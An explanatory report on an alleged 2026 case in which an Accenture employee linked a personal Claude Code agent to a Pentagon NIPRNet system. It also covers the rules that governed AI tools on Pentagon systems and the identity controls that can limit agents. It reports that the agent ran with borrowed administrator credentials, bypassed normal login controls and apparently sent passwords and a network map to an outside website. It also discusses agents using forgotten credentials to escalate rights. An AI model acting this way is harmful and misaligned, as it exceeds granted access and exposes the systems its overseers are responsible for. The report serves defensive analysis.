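# The personal AI coding agent reported to have run for two months on the Pentagon's NIPRNet

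## What was reported, and the background needed to follow it

In 2026, an employee of the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a US Defense Department computer system to a personal account for Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software for its user. According to unnamed sources, the program then worked for about two months on NIPRNet, the department's network for unclassified information, before anyone stopped it. The magazine WIRED published Vittoria Elliott's account on 29 October 2026. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Defense Department does not comment on its networks.

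Most of what the public knows about the case comes from that one article. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) retold it on the technology site The Next Web and noted that the site had not independently verified it. The other detailed retellings include no new witnesses either, so their agreement adds little evidence that the account is accurate.

### The reported sequence

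The most detailed English retelling, Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), dates the events only to "earlier this year". The employee wanted an AI agent to write code and put it into service. The work took place in a coding environment on NIPRNet, within a centralised system that several intelligence agencies use. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) calls this a production environment, meaning a system in real use rather than one kept for testing. Bot Mutiny does not call it that. The difference matters because a mistake in a production environment can do immediate damage, but the fuller accounts don't establish which kind it was.

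One of WIRED's sources said that the employee, to automate the work, gave the agent their credentials (the passwords, keys or similar tokens that prove a user's identity to a system). According to the source, this gave the agent administrator access (rights to change the system itself, for example to create servers) and let it bypass the security controls of the normal login. The agent then wrote code and saved it into the system. Cyberpresso's *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose*, an item in a daily security newsletter, adds that the agent did this under the employee's identity and also started cloud servers.

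The agent needed the internet for its tasks. While using it, the agent "appears" to have sent the employee's login credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website, which WIRED chose not to name. The word "appears" is WIRED's, and some of the coverage dropped it. The TechRadar headline for *It's 100 percent a national security threat* (Collins, 2026) presents the transfer as fact. Cyberpresso is more careful and describes the exact cause of the transfer as unclear. In *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), a source who knew of the incident could not say what the website did with the data or whether it still held them.

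After two months somebody identified the agent and, in Bot Mutiny's wording, the vulnerability was patched. The fuller accounts do not name the person who found it or say when the two months began or ended, so the discovery may have come shortly before the October article or more than half a year before it. WIRED's sources say Accenture did not at first report the matter to the government. Accenture says it met all its legal and contractual obligations.

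The phrase "Accenture contractor", which many headlines use, suggests a freelancer hired by Accenture. Bot Mutiny more precisely describes the person as an employee of Accenture, which is itself the government contractor. A second Chinese-language account, *美防務承包商曝資安危機* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, errs in the other direction. It says a defense company allowed its AI agent into the Pentagon's systems, as if the firm had approved the connection. The fuller accounts describe one employee with a personal account and do not say whether anyone at Accenture approved the connection.

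### Who makes which claim

The claims vary considerably in who vouches for them. The last column of the table lists the outlet that relayed each one from WIRED.

| Claim | Who makes it | How firmly | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Accenture employee linked a Pentagon system to a personal Claude Code account | Unnamed sources | Stated outright | Bot Mutiny |
| The login gave the agent administrator access | One unnamed source | Stated outright | Constantin |
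| The agent ran for two months before discovery | WIRED, citing sources | Stated outright, without dates | Bot Mutiny |
| The agent sent credentials and a network map to an outside website | WIRED | Hedged: it "appears" to have done so | Constantin |
| A stranger may be able to log in unnoticed | One unnamed source | Conditional: only if somebody compromised the outside service | Bot Mutiny |
| Accenture did not at first tell the government | Unnamed sources | Stated outright; Accenture says it complied with its obligations | Constantin |
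| Malicious code could travel from NIPRNet to a classified network | Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency who teaches at the advisory firm IANS | A possibility, with no claim that it happened | Cyberpresso |
| A network map would help an attacker choose targets | Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy | A general judgement | Cyberpresso |
| The allegations are without merit | An Accenture spokesperson | Flat denial, without naming the investigator | Constantin |

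Apart from the reporter, only Williams and Triner speak under their own names, and nothing in the coverage suggests that either saw the system. They explain what could follow if the account is true, but their expertise is not evidence for the account itself, which depends on anonymous sources. Constantin and Bot Mutiny both attribute the claim about the handed-over login to a single source, and most of the rest of the account depends on that claim.

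### NIPRNet and the classified networks

The Defense Department sorts its computer traffic by how secret it is and runs a separate network for each level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates the long-distance links, set out the levels in DISA's *Network Services*, a web page archived in 2012:

- NIPRNet carries data that are sensitive but unclassified.
- SIPRNet carries data classified as secret.
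- JWICS carries top secret data and "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that even people with a top secret clearance may see only if they have approval for that particular compartment.

NIPRNet usually stands for Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network. *Network Services (NS)*, an earlier DISA page archived in 2009, describes it as a global network for unclassified data that supports combat support applications, and lists internet access among its services. Employees and contractors use it as their office network for sending e-mail and browsing the web, as 凤凰网 explains, though it is heavily secured and its traffic to the internet passes through guarded gateways.

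NIPRNet's connection to the public internet makes the reported events technically possible, because Claude Code with a personal account must reach Anthropic's servers to work. Whether the gateways should have let this traffic through is a separate question.

SIPRNet and JWICS have no such route. Cyberpresso describes both as air-gapped, meaning cut off from the internet. At the user's end the gap is roughly physical, since a person who works at two levels commonly has separate terminals, or a switch between them, and a separate login for each network. Beyond the user's equipment, the networks can share cables, with strong encryption keeping the secret traffic unreadable to everyone else on the line. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Defense Information Systems Network (DISN) Responsibilities* (2012), an instruction on who may connect to the department's networks and how, treats NIPRNet and SIPRNet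 as two services on one shared infrastructure. It applies to the military and to defense contractors who use that infrastructure, and it has separate rules for "cross-domain" connections, the controlled points where information passes between networks at different levels.

None of the fuller accounts supports the 30 October 商傳媒 article's claim that the agent could reach SIPRNet as well as NIPRNet. Antipov (2026), in *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, places the agent on NIPRNet and mentions SIPRNet and JWICS only in connection with Williams's warning. The claim is also hard to reconcile with how the product works, since an agent whose model runs on Anthropic's commercial servers could not reach that model from a network without internet access.

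The error probably grew out of that warning. Developers often test tools and code on NIPRNet before moving them to the classified networks. Williams argues that someone with stolen credentials could hide a backdoor in a tool during testing, and that the backdoor might then travel with the tool through the controlled crossing to SIPRNet if reviewers missed it. The agent itself would stay on NIPRNet. WIRED reported no sign that this happened, and 凤凰网, Antipov and Cyberpresso all say there is no evidence of hackers in the classified systems.

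### Controlled unclassified information

The system reportedly held controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that the law or government policy still requires its holders to protect. Officials must review it before anyone releases it to the public.

CUI is a broad category. Bot Mutiny, following WIRED, mentions information about critical infrastructure, nuclear submarine propulsion and weaknesses that chemical or biological terrorists could exploit. Cyberpresso adds the exact location and quantity of radioactive material. These are general examples of CUI, and the fuller accounts do not specify which kinds this system contained or whether the agent opened any of it. The agent appears to have sent out the credentials, the passwords and the map.

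A large store of CUI can also be more sensitive than any single document in it. Williams's example, as reported by 凤凰网, is the location of hazardous material and the weak points of the building that holds it. Each fact may be unclassified alone, but an attacker who had both would know where to go and how to get in, so the combination may deserve classification. A central system shared by several intelligence agencies could bring such facts together, though this is an inference from the system's description and nobody has reported a specific case.

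### What an AI coding agent does

An AI coding agent carries out work itself, while an ordinary chatbot answers in text and leaves the user to act on the answer. The agent consists of a fairly simple program, which runs on the user's computer or on a server the user has logged in to, and a language model, which runs on its provider's machines. Claude Code is one such local program, and with a personal account, the model behind it runs on servers that Anthropic controls.

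Suppose a developer asks such an agent to add a page to a web application and start a server to run it. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The local program sends the request to the model over the internet, together with some standing instructions and a description of the folder in which it is running.
2. The model has no view of the folder beyond that description. It replies with a command, for example to open the application's settings file.
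3. The local program opens the file and sends the contents to the model. If somebody has left a password in the file, the password goes too.
4. The model replies with the next command. This may be a change to a file, a test, an instruction to a cloud service to start a server, or a request to an outside website.
5. The local program runs the command with the rights of the user who started it, and sends the output back, error messages included.
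6. The two parts repeat the exchange, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model reports that the task is complete.

Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it runs a command that changes something. Users can approve whole classes of commands in advance or turn off these requests so that the agent can work unattended. The fuller accounts do not describe the employee's settings or make clear whether the local program ran on the employee's own computer or on a machine inside the Pentagon's network.

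The reported login matters because a computer checks whether an account has the right to carry out a command, but cannot distinguish a command typed by a person from one written by a model. An agent with an administrator's credentials can therefore do whatever the administrator can do, and faster. The system's records will show the administrator's name unless someone has set up a separate identity for the agent.

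Data can leave the system in two ways during these steps. First, the agent by design sends file contents and command output to the provider in almost every round, because the model cannot work without them. If the employee used Claude Code in the usual way, some material from the Pentagon system went to Anthropic's servers throughout the two months. This is an inference from how the product works, and the coverage contains little about it. Second, the agent can run a command that contacts some other site, such as a code library, a hosting service or an online tool. The reported transfer of the credentials and the map was of the second kind, since the recipient was a third-party website.

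### Personal and managed accounts

The same program can run under very different terms and settings, depending on who holds the account. An individual opens a personal account with the AI company, usually with a private e-mail address and payment card. That person accepts the company's standard terms, can see the conversation history, and chooses the settings, including whether the company may train future models on the conversations, if it offers that choice. An employer cannot see any of this or close the account.

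With a managed account, the organisation is the customer. Its administrators decide who gets access, tie each account to the organisation's login system and withdraw it when somebody leaves. Depending on the product, they can also block certain commands or outside connections for every user and collect logs of what the agent did. The organisation's contract with the provider sets how long the provider keeps the data and what it may do with them. A government customer can also require that the model run on servers the government has approved for its information.

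Whether the account was personal or managed affects who could have limited the agent beforehand and who could reconstruct its work later. With a personal account, any surviving record of the employee's requests and the model's responses would be on the employee's computer or with Anthropic. Accenture and the Pentagon would have had to rely on their own systems' logs, or ask the employee or Anthropic for the rest. A managed account would not have made the reported login safe, because an agent with an administrator's credentials is powerful under either kind of account, and a careless command could send a password to the wrong website just as easily.

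## Which AI coding tools were allowed on Pentagon systems in 2026

In 2026, developers on unclassified Pentagon systems could lawfully use language models through GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's own AI portal, which was also open to contractors. The portal mostly offered chatbots, and the department conceded in February that its programmers lacked standard access to the coding tools common in private companies. Individual offices could approve more tools for their own systems, so a coding agent could in principle run on NIPRNet if it was approved first. None of the coverage mentions an approval for the employee's personal Claude Code account.

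### GenAI.mil

The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the portal in December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's models. In an e-mail published by Joint Base San antonio in Texas, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the service was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. The portal is intended for more than three million people, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The department's launch announcement says that all tools on the portal are certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cites a senior official's figure for the number of users by September.

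In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which builds agents to carry out tasks that users describe in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, introduced it as a tool for civilian and military personnel, so contractors may not have had it. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) cites a Pentagon official's count of more than 100,000 such agents, all permitted to handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data, so the department evidently did not object to AI agents as such.

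Gemini was the portal's only model family until 31 August, when OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbot Grok were added. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) mentions months of security testing before ChatGPT's arrival. Both probably arrived after the employee had connected the agent, since the two-month run ended before WIRED's article of 29 October and so must have started by about the end of August.

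### What programmers lacked

On 19 February 2026, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Army invited companies to offer AI coding tools. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for 'tens of thousands' of users* quotes their reason, which was that the department's developers had no "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to such tools. They wanted both assistants that work inside a code editor and agents that work from the command line and carry out several steps with little human help. Claude Code is a command-line agent. The tools also had to mark which code an AI had written.

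Army Contracting Command cancelled the entire call on 20 April without giving a reason (*Solicitation for AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Tools and Platforms*, 2026). Whether a developer had an approved command-line agent that spring or summer therefore depended on the office in charge of the system. The portal itself offered some help with code. A catalogue for Army users by the consultancy Deloitte lists a GenAI.mil function that analyses old code and rewrites it in modern languages.

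The department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), who sets its rules for computer systems, was also wary of agents that program by themselves. Guidance on the Department of Defense's site code.mil describes fully autonomous code agents as "not yet ready for widespread adoption or mission-critical use" and recommends AI that completes or drafts code for a human developer. The DoD CIO (2025) set up the repository behind the guidance in July 2025, and it last changed in February 2026, so the advice was fairly recent when the employee connected the agent. An office could still approve such an agent, because the guidance was only advice.

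### How a tool gets approved

A cloud service normally passes through three layers of approval before anyone may use it with CUI on a Pentagon system:

1. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of the service for the whole federal government. The February call asked for its "High" level.
2. DISA grants a provisional authorization at an "impact level", which fixes how sensitive the data on the service may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover CUI, and level 5 is the highest for unclassified data. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* gives levels 6 and 7 for classified networks.
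3. An authorizing official, who answers for the risk to a particular system, issues an authorization to operate.

Each approval covers a particular service, and does not necessarily extend to other services that run the same model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. In June 2025 Claude received approval at FedRAMP High and at impact levels 4 and 5. Anthropic could not see the prompts that department staff entered in these government deployments. The 2025 approval for government workloads would not have covered a personal account on Anthropic's commercial service.

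The clearest written rule is in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. It forbids anyone to put non-public code, configuration scripts or documentation into a generative AI service unless the service is hosted on the department's systems and has its approval. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) links the rule to officials' worry about leaks through commercial AI tools. The contract for an approved coding tool must prevent government data and prompts from being used to train outside models, and the department must be able to audit the tool's use.

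A personal account would fail the audit test even if its owner had switched off training. The instruction also refers to existing guidance against unapproved "click-through" licences, which users accept with a mouse click. People usually open personal accounts by accepting such a licence. The instruction also classes source code with a specific military or space application as controlled technical information, a type of CUI. If the agent's software had such an application, all of the agent's output was CUI.

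The instruction came too late to govern the original connection. It could have covered only the last weeks of the run, and only if the employee connected the agent in July or August. It allows exceptions on request. It also leaves in place the Director of National Intelligence's separate rules for intelligence agencies' systems, which may have applied to a system that several of those agencies used.

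The approval requirement predates the 2026 instruction, which ties it to DoDI 8500.01, the department's general cybersecurity instruction. The U.S. Army (2024) did the same in a memo on generative AI. The memo required an authorizing official to approve an AI tool on the department's networks, including its connections to other systems, before the tool used government data to create or retrain models. That requirement is narrower than the 2026 rule. The memo also binds only the Army, and nobody has said which part of the department owned the system in this case.

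### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude was also supposed to join GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of the model on the portal. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two, and it refused.

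On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The company received two formal letters on 4 March, and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Pentagon had publicly confirmed that the designation was "effective immediately".

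The deadline for removing Anthropic's products then moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but a memo from the CIO, Kirsten Davies, set 180 days instead. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the memo to 6 March, which means the period would have ended on 2 September. The court record dates the memo to 5 March.

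Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The text was almost identical to the first memo's, but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. Breaking Defense gives no reason for the change. A California injunction against one of the two designations also took effect on 2 April, so the department may have reworded the order to keep the removal going without relying on that designation.

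Each letter was based on a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the designation made under section 3252 of the defense procurement code, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused a law that Congress wrote to guard against sabotage by adversaries. The department could still choose another supplier.

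The other designation, which remained in effect, rests on section 4713 of the federal procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company must contest such a designation before the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend it while the case was pending. *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that on 25 September the court upheld the government's power to impose the restrictions, though it wrongly places the ruling in the previous year.

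The appeals court upheld Anthropic's supply chain risk designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

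### What the designations forbade contractors to do

Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude even for a civilian client. The law and the department's later orders were both narrower.

Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from procurement for national security systems. These include systems used for intelligence activities, so the system in this case may well have qualified, even though it was unclassified. The exclusion applies to what the government buys, directly or through its contractors.

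Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, reports that the government's lawyers conceded to the California court that the designation would not prevent a defense contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. They added that the department could forbid such use, but only by a different order.

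That comes close to what the Accenture employee reportedly did. However, the concession covered only writing software with Claude on a contractor's own computer and handing over the finished code. It did not allow anyone to give Claude a login to the government's system or connect an outside service to NIPRNet.

The reach of section 4713 is less clear. Anthropic stressed in its appeal brief (2026) that the section is a separate legal authority. MeriTalk said in April that it barred the use of Anthropic's models on defense contracts, which would include the Accenture employee's work. Wiley Rein noted at the time that the government had not issued an exclusion order under the 2018 act, so contractors had no general order to consult.

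In practice, the CIO's memos imposed the prohibition on most contractors. The March memo extended the removal to all current and future defense contracts. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify compliance by the end of the 180 days.

Notice of the ban spread slowly. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, though some contractors seem to have heard earlier. A contractor's employee could have gone months without hearing of the ban from the government. The date Accenture received notice is not public.

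### Was the agent "banned"?

凤凰网 calls Claude a banned AI in its headline and cites WIRED as saying that department staff are currently barred from using it. That was a fair description in October. Nobody has published the date the employee connected the agent, so it is unclear whether staff were barred from using Claude at that time.

No order singled out Anthropic in January or most of February. The company held a top secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The obstacle then was the user's account, which was outside the approved government service. An agent connected in January would still have been running when the ban came, and its user would have had to notice that the rules had changed.

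From 27 February to 29 September the department was phasing Claude out, and approved uses could continue in the meantime. The California court cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the ban. But a phase-out gives existing users time to leave, and it would be hard to read it as permission for a contractor to connect a new personal account. Most of the possible dates fall in this period. On those dates the account was still unapproved, and the removal orders also counted against it, though there is some doubt about when they bound a given contractor.

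The rules were simplest after 29 September, because the removal deadline had passed, the appeals court had ruled for the government and the new software instruction was in force. The employee must have first connected the agent before then, though it could still have been running in October.

The word "banned" therefore wrongly suggests that the problem was the choice of company, and a reader might conclude that another firm's agent would have been acceptable. A personal Gemini account would also have needed approval, even though the department had put a government version of Gemini on every desktop. Only approval from the responsible official could have made the employee's account lawful in any of the three periods, and no report of the case mentions that the employee had it or asked for it.

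### How common unapproved use is

The department's security staff had treated unapproved AI as a problem before WIRED's article. In June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that unauthorised "shadow AI" tools could leak data, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. The same agency had granted Anthropic its clearance after 18 months of vetting. Congress separately ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software.

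It is unknown whether what the Accenture employee did was rare or common among Pentagon contractors. Officials were plainly worried, but their warnings are weak evidence of how often people did what they warned against. The code.mil guidance puts adoption of generative AI at 44% in government and 54% across industries, without separating approved tools from personal accounts. GenAI.mil's two million weekly users were using approved tools, but some of them may also have kept private accounts.

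## How one login gave the agent administrator access

According to the unnamed source whose account Constantin and 凤凰网 relay, the agent used the employee's own login to get administrator access and bypass the normal login controls. The employee wanted the agent to write code and start cloud servers. If the account is right, the agent did not have to break in, because the system accepted a valid login and granted the rights that came with it.

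Starting servers is an administrator's task, so the employee's account probably already had at least some administrator rights. A more precise explanation isn't possible because nobody has published the system's settings, including what kind of login it required, what else the account could do, and which standard safeguards were in place.

### The normal login

Most people log in to Pentagon networks with a Common Access Card (CAC), an identity card with a chip. Military personnel, civilian employees and many contractors carry one. The chip holds private keys, which are secret numbers that the card uses to sign data, and certificates, in which the department vouches that a particular key belongs to a particular person. A login goes roughly like this:

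1. The user puts the card into a reader and types a PIN. The card checks the PIN itself and unlocks its private key.
2. The system sends the card some random data.
3. The card signs the data with the private key and returns the signature with the certificate. The key never leaves the chip.
4. The system checks that the signature fits the certificate, that the department issued the certificate, and that nobody has revoked it.
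5. The system finds the account that belongs to the certificate and opens it, with whatever rights that account has.

This is a form of multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two different kinds of proof to log in. Here they are something the user has (the card) and something the user knows (the PIN), so a thief who gets only one of them can't log in. Recording a login doesn't help a thief either, because the random data are different every time.

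Two Pentagon instructions set the main rules. DoDI 8520.02 covers the certificates, and DoDI 8520.03 ties the strength of the login to the sensitivity of what it gives access to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, has matching requirements in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control IA-2 requires a unique identity for each user, and its enhancement IA-2(1) requires multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts.

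Some people need to get into the department's systems without a CAC, including retirees, family members and people new to government. MeriTalk reported in March 2026 that the department had recently moved responsibility for this access to a different defense field activity. An Accenture employee who could start servers would more likely have had a card, though none of the fuller accounts mentions one.

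If the employee did have a card, it is unclear how the reported handover worked, because a user can paste a password into a conversation with an AI agent but not a private key that never leaves the card's chip.

### Sessions, tokens and keys

What happens after the login probably explains the agent's access. Asking for a PIN at every click would be impractical, so the system opens a session, during which it treats the user as already identified. It gives the user's software a token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each later request. The system then checks the token instead of the card until the session ends.

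Programs that run with nobody at the keyboard often use an access key instead, which is in effect a long password for software. A developer typically creates one after logging in normally and stores it where the program can find it. These credentials differ a good deal in what they prove:

| Credential | What a successful check establishes | Can a program use it without the person? | How long it usually works |
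|---|---|---|---|
| Card and PIN | The card was in the reader and someone typed the right PIN | No, if each login needs the card and PIN afresh | Until the card expires or the department revokes it |
| Password alone | Someone or something supplied the password | Yes | Until someone changes it |
| Session token | A login took place earlier | Yes, while the session lasts | Minutes to days |
| Access key | Someone or something supplied the key | Yes | Until it expires or someone withdraws it, which may be never |

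Even the card only establishes who opened the session. If the employee logs in with card and PIN and then starts an agent on the same computer, under the same account, the agent's commands go out with the employee's token. That token passes every system check because it is real and the employee did log in. Only other signs, such as the speed or pattern of the commands, could reveal the agent.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 on identity for AI agents, describes this arrangement as common because developers find it convenient to run agents on their own machines under their own accounts. According to the post, this undermines "non-repudiation", the ability to prove who did something so that the person cannot later deny it. In the Accenture case, if someone disputed a piece of code saved under the employee's name, the name alone would not show whether the employee had written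 it or even read it.

Access keys and most tokens are even weaker evidence of who is using them. As NIST points out, a static key does not prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Some newer tokens work only with a second secret held by the software that first received the token, so a thief who copies only the token to another computer can't use it. This protects much less against an agent with broad access to the employee's own machine, where both secrets may be within reach.

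The source's remark that the agent could avoid the normal login controls has at least two plausible meanings. The employee may have logged in properly and let the agent work inside the open session, so that the agent never had to use the card and PIN. Or the employee may have supplied a password, token or key that the system accepted through another route, such as the interface that cloud services offer to automated programs. Neither explanation requires a flaw in the card, but both are inferences because nobody has described how the agent got in.

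Two pieces of evidence weakly support the second reading. The agent appears to have sent passwords as well as login credentials to an outside website, which suggests that a program could copy at least some of the login information it had. It also reportedly ran for two months, far longer than an ordinary session, but the employee could have opened a new session every working day. It is unclear from the reports whether the agent ever worked while the employee was away.

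### Controls that limit what a login can do

SP 800-53 lists several controls that reduce the harm a borrowed login can do. Officials choose and adjust controls from this catalogue for each system, so this system may not have had them.

Under control AC-6 (least privilege), each account should have only the rights its user needs for the work. The control also covers processes that act on behalf of users, a description that fits an AI coding agent well, although NIST wrote it before such agents existed. If the employee needed to start small test servers, the account could have allowed that and little else, and the agent would have inherited the same narrow rights.

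Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to people or ordinary programs. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so an administrator can list them, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), raises the open question of how to set an agent's minimum rights when nobody can fully predict its actions. Administrators can be tempted to grant too much access so that the work doesn't stall. According to NIST's August post, agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause unintended damage, such as deleting an entire codebase.

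One enhancement to AC-6 stops chosen software from running with higher rights than the person who started it. It would not have blocked the agent, because the agent reportedly had the same rights as the employee.

**Separate administrator accounts.** Many organisations give an administrator two accounts, an ordinary one for e-mail and everyday work and a privileged one for changing the system. AC-6(2) requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account or role for their other tasks. An agent with only the ordinary login could write code but could not start a server. However, an employee who wants the agent to start servers has a reason to hand over the privileged login too, and according to the source, starting servers was one purpose of the handover.

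**Short-lived credentials.** A copied credential is less useful if it expires sooner. Control AC-12 requires systems to end sessions automatically under conditions that the organisation sets, IA-11 requires users to prove their identity again at set moments, and IA-5 covers the handling and replacement of passwords and keys. On 15 September 2026, NIST published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as recommendations to agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, check and revoke tokens, including those that programs use to reach a service. The employee must have connected the agent before the guidelines came out.

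Expiry would have limited what an outsider could do with a leaked token, but it would have restricted the agent less, because an employee who wants the work to continue can log in again.

**Approval for sensitive actions.** A system can refuse to run certain commands until a person confirms them. Claude Code's permission requests work this way, but they are answered by the user, who wants the job done. A stricter control, AC-3(2) (dual authorization), requires two people to approve chosen actions. If creating a server had required a colleague's approval, a second person would have had a chance to question it.

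A user whose agent asks permission every few minutes learns to click "allow" without reading. NIST's August post compares this to "MFA bombing", in which an intruder who has a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. The post also warns that an agent can obtain credentials by asking the user for a password. One remedy under development for frequent requests is to have the user approve a whole plan in advance, which means fewer interruptions but more to read at once.

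**Separate identities for software.** Control IA-9 calls for unique identification of services and applications before they communicate with other parts of a system. In Pentagon identity policy, servers, devices and software with such identities are "non-person entities". Under DoDI 8520.02, they can have certificates, as people can. The department therefore had a way to distinguish software from human users well before 2026. DoDI 8520.04 governs access management, which determines what a person or program may do once identified.

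An AI agent with its own identity would have its own name, credentials and rights, with a recorded link to the person it works for. NIST's August post recommends this in place of credential sharing, which it calls a bad idea "in all contexts". A separate identity would let an administrator cut off the agent without locking out the employee. None of the accounts suggests that the agent in this case had one, and the report that it acted under the employee's identity suggests it did not.

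### An invented example: a request for a server

This example is invented and does not use the Pentagon system's settings. A developer, Ellison, has administrator rights on a cloud system with a test area and a live area, which holds software in daily use. Ellison asks an agent to publish a new web page. The agent concludes that the quickest way is to create a large server in the live area and open it to the internet, and sends the system a command to do so.

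In the first version, the agent has Ellison's login. In the second, it has its own identity, "agent-12", and is allowed to create up to two small servers in the test area. Its credentials expire after an hour, and another administrator, Okafor, must approve anything beyond its limits.

| Check | With Ellison's login | With the agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the credential valid? | Yes. Ellison logged in with card and PIN this morning | Yes. The system issued it to agent-12 twenty minutes ago |
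| Who is making the request? | Ellison | agent-12, on behalf of Ellison |
| May this identity create servers? | Yes, of any size in either area | Yes, small ones in the test area |
| Is this particular server allowed? | Yes | No. It is too large, in the wrong area and open to the internet |
| Does anyone else have to agree? | No | Yes, Okafor |
| What happens? | The server starts within a minute | The system holds the request until Okafor answers |
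| What does the record show? | Ellison created a server | agent-12 requested a server for Ellison and is waiting for approval |

Every check passes in the middle column, and each works as designed, but none of them tests whether Ellison knows about the server.

Suppose the system also requires the card and PIN again before anyone creates a server. The borrowed login is no longer enough, so the agent has to stop. But if a PIN request then appears on Ellison's screen during a busy afternoon, Ellison may well enter the PIN and go back to work. The check confirms that Ellison was present, which the system couldn't confirm before, but not that Ellison understood the request.

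If the agent had asked for one small test server, both versions would have allowed it, but the record would have shown that software made the request only if the agent had used its own identity.

The limited identity also has gaps. A rule about creating servers doesn't stop the agent from sending a file to an outside website, which takes a separate control on outbound traffic. And if Ellison's password is in a settings file, the agent may find it and use it. NIST's August post warns that even a tightly restricted agent may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain higher rights. A reader made a more basic objection in a comment under the post, that permissions control how far an agent can reach but not what it does there. That is true of agents and employees alike, but narrower access still leaves less that can go wrong.

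### Zero trust and the 2027 deadline

The Pentagon's zero trust programme is meant to make the system less dependent on a single successful login. In older networks, a user who had logged in could often move around fairly freely. Under zero trust, managers assume that adversaries are already in the network, so they must keep checking users and devices as they move through it (DefenseScoop, 2024).

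A mature zero trust system could have made the reported arrangement harder. It could compare the device behind a request with the one the employee normally uses, require a new login before a sensitive change, or block the coding environment from reaching parts of the network that the employee had no reason to visit. But an agent doing the employee's usual work on the employee's approved computer and in the employee's session would pass many of these checks. Zero trust is aimed mostly at intruders who pretend to be a legitimate user, and in this case a legitimate user had reportedly given the agent access.

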